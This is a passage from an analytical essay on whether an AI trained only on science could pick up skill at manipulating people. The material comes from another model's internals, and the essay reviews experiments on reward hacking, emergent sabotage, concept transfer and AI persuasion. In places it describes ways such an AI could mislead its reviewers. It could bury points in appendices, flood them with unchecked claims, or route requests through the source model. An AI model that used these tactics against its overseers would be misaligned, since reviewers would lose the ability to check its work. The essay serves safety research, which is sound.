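They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They also tried adding worked examples for three other chatbots, which might have taught the model that a description predicts behaviour. With these examples but no paraphrases, the model did no better than before fine-tuning. With both paraphrases and examples, accuracy rose with model size in GPT-3 and LLaMA-1.

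The models recalled descriptions much more easily than they followed them. With enough data, even the smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest, but they remained worse at acting on them. Ryle would have expected this gap between descriptive and procedural knowledge. If a tester asked such a model what Pangolin does, it would answer correctly, but the answer would be very weak evidence that it could do the same.

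Models did worse when they had to combine two facts. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German. Asked to reply as Latent's assistant, the best model averaged 9% over the seven tasks. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, so they were not just guessing. Any account of manipulation taken from a language model's internals would consist of many such facts, found in different places, which an interpreter would have to combine.

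These rates are low, but the models are several generations old, and accuracy rose with model size. The test was also harder than an interpreter's task would be, because it banned written reasoning. An interpreter could keep notes on its findings and work through them step by step. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a modern system would fail to act on what it had extracted.

"The Reversal Curse" by Berglund and colleagues describes another failure. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce his name when asked to complete a sentence about who had been mayor. Training on the fact in one order did not make it available in the other. If something similar happened with features, an interpreter could learn that flattering sentences activate a certain direction without getting any better at writing them. This is only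 an analogy, and an interpreter that could write down its findings could reverse them itself.

### Descriptions combined with reward

The same study includes an experiment in which a description made a large difference. Berglund and colleagues took a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the chatbot descriptions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The prompt asked in English for a film review, and the reward for a reply $y$ was

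$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y),$$

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and $\text{is\_german}(y)$ is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. A model that wrote glowing reviews in English could earn at most 1 point. German was worth ten times as much, but nothing in the prompt hinted at it.

A control model had the same fine-tuning but without any descriptions of Pangolin. It learned to write more positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95, but it never began answering in German. The model trained on the descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs for each model.

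The model used the description to find the right behavior, and the reward made that behavior reliable rather than occasional. By the end, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named some other chatbot, so it was no longer using the description. This looks much like Ryle's picture of training, except that the model needed a fact to start on the right behavior.

For a science-only AI, the equivalent reward would be people's reactions to it. An extracted account of flattery might give the system little skill by itself but still help it learn much faster once it could see whether its remarks worked. Testing the interpreter only right after extraction would not detect this effect.

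Later experiments studied behaviour closer to what worries safety researchers. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reported that training models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, but contain no examples of it, could make the models reward hack more or less often. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

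The effect went in both directions, which suggests that the documents changed the models' inclinations rather than their abilities, because reading about Claude's tendencies is unlikely to make a model forget how to cheat. A description of a model's own character may be enough to bring out or hold back an ability the model already has. Such a description could not bring out the ability to manipulate people in a science-only AI that lacked it.

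MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, wrote synthetic documents describing actual techniques for cheating on programming tests and mixed them into a model's ordinary training text at a rate of 1%. One technique ends the program early with the signal for success, so the tests appear to have passed. Another redefines equality so that every comparison comes out true. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were vulnerable to these techniques and that Anthropic had used to train one of its commercial models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming tests, including sabotaging code.

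Like the German experiment, this one combined description with reward, so we cannot tell from the final behaviour how much effect the documents would have had alone. The model could also already write code, and each trick takes only a line or two. The wider misbehaviour is more worrying for the proposal because it went beyond anything in the documents about cheating. But the model had learned from human text, which includes many stories of sabotage and betrayal, and a science-only AI would have seen much less of that material.

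### What the models could already do

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 could perform all seven tasks before their experiments began. Its training data included a great deal of German, and the description of Pangolin added only information about when to use it. If the description had named a language missing from the training data, the model could have learned that Pangolin responds in that language without being able to write any of it.

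A science-only AI could not take for granted the skills that persuasion requires, such as telling whether somebody is bored, hurt or eager to please, and choosing words that suit their mood. People who follow advice on flattery use these skills without noticing. For example, someone who reads "Don't overdo it" already has some idea of what overdoing it would be. Berglund and colleagues suggest testing models on tasks with no examples in their original training, which would be much closer to the interpreter's position.

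An interpreter would also have to judge which descriptions are accurate, because a language model's internals reflect romances and advertisements as well as accurate accounts of how people behave. Berglund and colleagues studied a simple form of this problem. They trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets. For some of the chatbots, they also included evidence, which agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's description for 92% of the chatbots for which it had no such evidence. However, the model only had to recall the more reliable description, and early attempts to make it act on that description were inconclusive. An interpreter with no independent evidence about people could not tell which of its sources was reliable.

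### The AlphaZero study

In all these experiments, somebody wrote the descriptions in English. To test extraction, researchers have to take something out of one network's internals, teach it to a learner that lacks it, and measure the learner's performance before and after. The nearest published example comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and taught them first to a weaker copy of the program and then to four grandmasters. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

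AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move together with an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses these to explore possible continuations, and it settles on a preferred line of play. It also leaves behind a record of inferior lines that it considered. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept motivates a plan, the concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along an inferior one. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activation at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of an inferior line. They looked for the vector $v$ that solves

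$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, so the vector is sparse and depends on only a few of the network's numbers. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so the method presumably requires some margin. Each step of the game adds one constraint, and the inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. Schut and colleagues also added inferior lines that leave the preferred line a move or two later, which narrows the range of possible vectors and makes the one they find more likely to be meaningful.

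The method uses no human labels. To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 points apart and kept positions where they disagreed about the best move. By the usual rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker.

### Teaching a weaker copy

A vector might not describe anything useful for playing chess, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts they could teach to another network. The student was a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training. For each concept, they chose the latest checkpoint that picked the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This gave them a student that could play chess but had not yet learned the concept.

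They searched for positions in which the concept's constraints hold, called these prototypes, and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. On the training positions, they adjusted the student to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big),$$

where $\pi_t(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each move in position $x$, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student's score was how often it chose the teacher's move in test positions that it had not seen.

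The students improved quickly. After 50 epochs (passes through a small set of prototypes), they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. The preprint gives the upper end of the range as 100,000, and its appendix mentions 5 epochs instead of 50. The ratio between the numbers means little because an epoch and a round of self-play are quite different amounts of work. AlphaZero also had to discover good moves through self-play, whereas the students received them from the teacher.

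In this part of the study, a control group of students trained on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games, also with the teacher's moves, and improved significantly less. A strong teacher alone therefore does not explain the gain, and using the concept vector to select positions mattered too.

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts were eliminated at the teachability stage. They attribute this to the requirement that the student be a checkpoint with less than 20% agreement, so the figure is not the share of lessons that failed. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters, although a manipulator might not need many.

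### Teaching grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero.

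| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The journal article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.) Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

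In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if Black has made that pawn move but lost otherwise. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

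Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles between the two tests. The scores could therefore have risen because the players got used to the format or learned to expect odd answers. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, which they call priming, and reply that top players look for unusual moves anyway. That seems plausible, but a player who has just missed 12 puzzles out of 12 has a strong reason to look harder for unusual moves.

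The statistics are also weaker than they appear. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If scores changed by whole numbers of puzzles, with 8 of the 13 concepts improving and 2 getting worse, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, and all the data come from four people. Schut and colleagues fairly call the human study a proof of concept, and the results from the student networks are better evidence.

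### What the chess result means for the interpreter

In the study, students learned concepts that the researchers had not known to look for and still find hard to put into words. A science-only AI might do something similar with a direction that it could not interpret. It could collect the passages that activate the direction most strongly and train itself on the source model's continuations of them. It could do this without identifying the direction as flattery, so the difficulty of labelling features would not be a safeguard.

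However, the students learned from positions marked with the teacher's preferred moves, and the vector only determined which positions to use. They gained the skill by imitating a stronger player on well-chosen examples, which is a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Nobody tested whether a student could have learned anything from the vector alone, or from the positions without the moves. For the interpreter, the corresponding examples would be passages in which people flatter one another, so an AI that trained on them would again be learning from human text.

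The students could also already play chess. Schut and colleagues write that they could not train a student from scratch on the prototypes alone because chess is too complex, so they started from a checkpoint. Their published learning curves begin with a network that had already been through 16,000 rounds of training and could move the pieces correctly and judge an ordinary position. The conversational equivalent would be a system that had talked to people for a long time and lacked only a few refinements. A science-only AI would be closer to the untrained student that Schut and colleagues did not think they could teach.

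The teacher and student also had the game in common. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network although the program had never seen a human game, probably because people and AlphaZero were trying to win under the same rules and so found the same ideas useful. This shared background gave the students, human or otherwise, something to relate a new concept to. A system trained on physics and mathematics would lack that background for concepts about manipulation, because it has never wanted something from another person.

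Success was also easier to measure in chess. Each student's score was its agreement with AlphaZero, which plays better than anyone, so choosing the same moves is good evidence of skill. But an interpreter that continued conversations exactly as the source model would might still fail to persuade real listeners, because persuasion in text may not match what works on them.

Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept the result. Ryle's followers can say the grandmasters improved through examples and practice, since nobody gave them a list of truths. Intellectualists can say the grandmasters learned that certain plans work in certain positions. Every player could already make each move, as Pavese's account requires.

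An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one student network only the vector, a second the positions without moves, and a third the positions with moves. A fourth student would start out knowing only the rules and receive the vector, the positions and the moves. If the fourth student learned almost nothing, that would support the view that extraction adds to an existing skill but does not create one. If it learned quickly, the argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people would be much weaker.

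A science-only AI would start with more than the rules, though. To write reports that engineers can follow, it would already have to be able to choose which results to mention, which to put first and which to leave for an appendix. Learning that readers seldom check appendices would be enough to let it mislead people with the abilities it already had, possibly without further training. Learning that people dislike excessive praise would help it much less, because it would still have to judge how much praise a particular person finds excessive. A description could therefore most easily transfer the techniques that work in written reports, which are what the AI's operators would ask it to produce.

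## What persuading real people requires

Whether extracted knowledge would help a system persuade people depends on what changes people's minds. Researchers can measure this directly by asking people for an opinion, having an AI argue with them, and then asking again. By varying one thing at a time, such as the size of the model or the advice it receives, they can find out which factors matter. An interpreter could gain only the factors that are present in the source model's internals.

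### Experiments on political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation that averaged nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For one version of GPT-4o, it was nearly 12 points.

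Larger models tended to persuade better, with the effect rising by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. The training that developers add afterwards could matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Telling the model about the person it was trying to persuade made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, and they also trained models on these details and on age, education, ideology, party and other facts. Personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than 1.

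Each model also received one of eight instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Four specified a technique: telling stories, pointing out that other people agree, fitting the argument to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or drawing out the listener's own views before arguing (deep canvassing). Another drew on parliamentary debate, another described all the techniques and let the model choose, and the last was to use plenty of facts and evidence.

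The request for facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The next-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains this. They used GPT-4o to find 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

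The extra claims were less often true. A model with web search rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but only 62% of those made by the newer version of GPT-4o when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under its other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. But lying did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded no better.

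### Whether a decoded strategy would help

If naming a strategy adds little to a model's persuasiveness, one decoded from a model's internals may add little too. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes to detect rhetorical strategy and the listener's personality, but in the political experiments, techniques and personal details were among the factors that mattered least.

The comparison is inexact because these models already had the skills named in the instructions, much as GPT-3 could already write German when it was given a description of Pangolin. An instruction to tell a story mostly restricts what such a model does, which may be why some techniques did worse than letting the model choose its own approach. A science-only AI could gain more from the description but would be less able to act on it.

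Facts also lose their advantage when the aim is to make people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 UK adults, most of whom talked to a model that urged them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

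This result leaves more room for psychological technique, but not much more, since even the worst strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the best. The experiment did not include a plain instruction for comparison, so it cannot show how much naming a technique added. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the petition, and getting them to sign is easier than changing an opponent's mind.

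### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations. Some talked to a human persuader, some to an AI persuader, and a control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by giving information.

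The researchers gave the human experts a good chance to persuade people. The most persuasive could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
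| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from the coaching experiment alone, where the AI did about a point better than its overall average.)

The coaching is a useful test of how much a description can improve a skill. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could pick any moment in a past conversation and see what the AI would have said. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but they gained only 1.0 point in persuasiveness, too small to distinguish from zero. They had the AI's strategy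 in plain English, with worked examples and feedback, which is much more than someone interpreting a model's internals would get from a set of features.

The debaters could not match the AI's speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Writing quickly requires no knowledge of people, so a science-only AI would have this advantage from the start.

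Speed seems to help the AI persuade because it lets the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, however. The coached debaters' increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies that they made between four and five per conversation, yet they moved opinion as far as the slowed AI did with 12. Perhaps they chose better claims or judged their listeners better. If so, understanding people can partly make up for a shortage of facts, and a persuader who lacked both would do badly.

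AI also did better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is less reassuring if the listener is a reviewer who has to approve a design that afternoon.

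### Manipulation as distinct from persuasion

Giving people accurate and relevant facts is not manipulation, so a system could do well in these experiments without manipulating anyone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements.

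Some participants discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was given no specific techniques and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

When Gemini's instructions named manipulative techniques, a second model classified 30.3% of its replies on public policy as containing one, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Yet participants changed their opinions about equally often either way. On investments, naming the techniques made participants more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but no more likely to reverse their view or to stake money. On supplements, it made them more likely to switch to the one Gemini promoted. Akbulut and colleagues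 counted manipulative replies only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how much manipulation produced the effects on investments and supplements.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. This doesn't show that these tactics caused the differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) described it as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world. That description overstates the study's realism, because the investment funds, supplements and charities were all invented.

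A persuader can also manipulate people with false facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o talk to Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the model was told to use only accurate claims, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6.

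This seems to conflict with the finding that a Llama model persuaded no better when it made things up. The subject matter probably explains the difference. A political policy usually has true facts on both sides, but Costello and colleagues rated 91% of their participants' conspiracy theories as false, so an honest advocate had little to say for them. Lying helps most when there are few true arguments to make, which might also be the case for an AI arguing for a bad design.

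Listeners' own judgment provides little protection against false claims. In the debater experiments, whether listeners felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### The ingredients that internals could supply

These experiments suggest five things that a persuader needs. Reading a source model's internals would fully supply none of them.

| Ingredient | Supplied by reading internals? | Reason |
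|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | Partly | Features can describe a style, but writing in it is a skill |
| Facts relevant to the listener | Partly | The source model holds many facts, but extraction can garble them |
| A model of this listener | Partly | The internals describe people in general, not the person being addressed |
| Feedback from listeners | Not supplied | Nobody is responding, though the results of past feedback may be present |
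| A channel to listeners | Not supplied | Access depends on the interpreter's operators |

All the models in these experiments were fluent, so the results cannot show how much fluency matters. A science-only AI would need to write clear technical English for its reports, and that might be enough to persuade readers who expect it.

The AI would also have many of the facts it needed to persuade reviewers. If it proposed a transit system, it could produce 37 claims about tunnels and passenger flow faster than a reviewer could check one. Reviewers would know more about the subject than most participants in the debater experiments did, which should help them. In those experiments, the AI's lead was 7.0 points with less knowledgeable listeners and 5.4 with more knowledgeable ones. That difference is modest, and none of the listeners could look things up at leisure, as an engineer can. To persuade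 people about immigration or vaccines, the AI would need facts about human affairs, which it would have to get from the source model.

The personalisation experiments measured the value of giving the persuader extra information about the listener. Even without that information, the persuader could read the listener's replies and interpret them using what it already knew about people. The small effect of personalisation therefore doesn't show that a persuader hardly needs a model of its listener. Findings also differ somewhat on how much the extra information helps. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile persuaded significantly better.

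An interpreter that relied on a general picture of people could also be using one that describes people unlike its listener. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the invented example of two societies that respond differently to flattery is plausible. A source model may represent both societies, but the interpreter would have to work out which one its listener belonged to.

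Conversation persuades people more than a written message does. In the 2025 study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%, or 3.6 points. In conversation the model could respond to objections, but the conversations probably also contained much more text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from responding.

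The same figures imply that the written messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. This weakens the objection that a one-way report gives its author very little influence. A science-only AI that could only submit reports would be less persuasive, but still effective if its readers were attentive, as reviewers are paid to be and the participants were.

### Feedback from listeners

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations to imitate what had worked. This made no clear difference to persuasion. They also used 56,283 conversations with known outcomes to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a listener's opinion would change given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least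 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The reward model added 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models from the large developers gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts may have been too alike for choosing between them to matter.

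The reward model led the Llama models to make more claims, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gain. They made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add

$$1.15 \times 0.3 \approx 0.35 \text{ points},$$

or about 15% of the total. The calculation is rough because the figure of 0.3 comes from comparing instructions, not training methods. Still, the reward model had apparently learned something about listeners besides their response to the number of claims. This counts against the idea that persuasion is mostly a matter of supplying information, and it suggests that feedback can teach a system things that nobody has thought to put in an instruction.

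A source model's internals cannot provide new feedback of this kind, but a chatbot's internals may contain the results of old feedback, as with sycophancy. An interpreter could get a summary of many raters' reactions from the changes made in post-training, without running any trials itself.

The usefulness of that summary depends on what the raters were judging. Helpfulness ratings record whether people liked an answer, not whether it changed their minds. A reward model trained on changes of opinion would be a much more dangerous object to study, because its purpose would be to predict how far a reply will persuade a listener. Operators choosing a source model would therefore need to know how its developers trained it, not only what text they used.

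The UK AI Security Institute already treats recorded outcomes as sensitive. Its policy prevented the researchers from releasing most transcripts of the debater experiments, partly to protect personal data and partly because conversations labelled with their effects could be used to train persuasive models.

An interpreter might learn from stored feedback that raters, on average, disliked repetition, but it would need live feedback to learn that the person now reading the third paragraph has become suspicious. Without live feedback, it would not know when to change course.

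### How much a very capable system would need

Every system in these experiments learned about persuasion from human text before it received any advice or practice. A much more capable reasoner might not need so much preparation. It could infer from reviewers' requests for summaries that they have limited time, and it might guess that they cannot check every claim. If it also learned that people are more easily persuaded by many specific claims, true or not, that one sentence would give it the main lesson of the political experiments.

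That lesson would be unusually easy to apply. Technical authors already write down many specific claims, whereas telling a good story requires some sense of what an audience cares about. By Pavese's standard, the lesson is a description that a science-only AI could act on. The weak results for named strategies are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because the most effective instruction also required the least knowledge of people.

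The experiments also cover a narrow range of situations. Most participants were strangers to their persuader, the conversations were short and typed, and the stakes were a policy opinion, a signature or a pound. An AI that worked with the same engineers for months could gain their trust, which might make them easier to persuade than survey participants, but the engineers would also have months to catch its mistakes.

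A capable reasoner might also need fewer trials than the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model. There is a statistical limit if all it sees is each listener's opinion before and after. Suppose it wants to know which of two approaches works better on average, and that changes of opinion vary between people with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

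$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

listeners for each approach. If $\sigma$ is 20, a difference of 2 points, slightly less than the advantage of asking for facts over the plain instruction, requires about 1,600 listeners per approach. A difference of 10 points requires only 64. Greater intelligence does not remove the noise in this measurement, so a system with few listeners could discover only large effects this way.

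However, a persuader can act on its best guess long before the evidence is statistically significant, and a listener usually gives it more information than a change in one number. Somebody who replies "You've already said that, and it still doesn't answer my question" has explained what went wrong. A system that understood the reply could correct itself after a single trial. A science-only AI might take it as a neutral remark about repetition and miss the irritation, so it would need some of the knowledge its designers left out before it could learn quickly from people.

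## Using the source model's machinery instead of describing it

The source model already produces flattery, argument and sympathy when a prompt calls for them. An interpreter that cannot flatter someone by following a description of flattery could still have the source model produce it, or copy the part of the model that produces it.

### Running and steering the source model

The easiest way for the interpreter to use the source model is to call it as a tool, sending it text and passing the reply on to a person. In the debater experiments, a program that only copied messages between the listener and the AI would have persuaded people exactly as well as the AI did, because listeners would have read the same words. Such a program contains no knowledge of people and never reads an activation. It needs only permission to run the model and a request, which can be crude. An AI with no information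 about reviewers except that they accept some reports and reject others could ask the source model for help getting one accepted.

Steering would suit an AI that had found a flattery direction but could not put flattery into words. It would have to choose the direction carefully, because the one that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

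$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for texts with and without the concept, $\Sigma$ records how activations vary among texts of the same kind, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is just the difference between the averages, which is the usual steering direction. When $\lambda$ is smaller, $w_\lambda$ turns away from directions in which texts of the same kind vary a lot. This makes it a better detector, because that variation would blur the score.

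The experiments covered chatbots from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. The best detectors scored a random example of the concept above a random counterexample 96 to 98% of the time. For truthfulness, though, steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the plain difference, when both were set to disturb the models equally on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two methods worked about equally well.

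How well a steering vector works also depends on the text used to make it. Ye and colleagues got much better vectors from prompts that only asked for a behaviour than from finished answers. When they added a finished answer to the prompt, success at the last position roughly halved, to about 25%. An interpreter that gathered finished examples of flattery would therefore probably get a poor steering vector from them. It could improve the vector by trial and error, as long as it could keep running the source model.

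### Moving a direction into another model

The interpreter might instead try to install the direction in its own network. It cannot copy the numbers across, because two networks' activations usually differ in length and in what each entry stands for. Researchers get around this by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map,

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b,$$

from the activations of model A to those of model B. A steering direction $\delta$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and the direction becomes $M\delta$ in the second model.

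Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between their three models on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment. Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, detectors transferred from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detectors. Steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the detectors in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than the Wikipedia passages.

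Transfer also works between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters also changed the language of replies from one with 9 billion. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a small model's directions to steer a larger one. The method in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) pairs the vectors that the two models use for output words, so the models don't have to process the same texts, but the vectors must be arranged similarly in both.

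In all these cases the receiving model already had the ability. The larger Gemma model could write the other languages before anyone steered it, and the imported direction only made it do so. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses image models as receivers, but its tests also use concepts that both models share.

A science-only AI would have no such ability to switch on, and the map itself would probably fail. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which chooses $M$ to minimise

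$$\sum \lVert h_B - M h_A - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the penalty on large entries in $M$. Suppose that operators fit the map on physics papers, and that the source model's activations never vary along the flattery direction $\delta$ in those papers. Then $M\delta$ has no effect on the errors in the first term, and the second term pushes it to zero. The direction disappears in transit. In practice a little variation would remain, and rescaling the result to a useful strength would mostly amplify noise.

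Operators could fit the map on novels and letters instead, but then the science-only AI would have to process human writing. Its activations might track features such as spelling and sentence length, and the map would then match the source model's representation of flattery to whichever such features tended to occur with flattery in those texts.

### Passing internal states between models

A model's working memory carries much more than a direction, which carries a single property. As most language models process a text, they store two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each word at each layer. The model uses this store, the KV cache, when it processes later words, so it does not have to process the whole text again. If a second model could use the cache, it would receive what the first model had computed from the text without any words passing between them.

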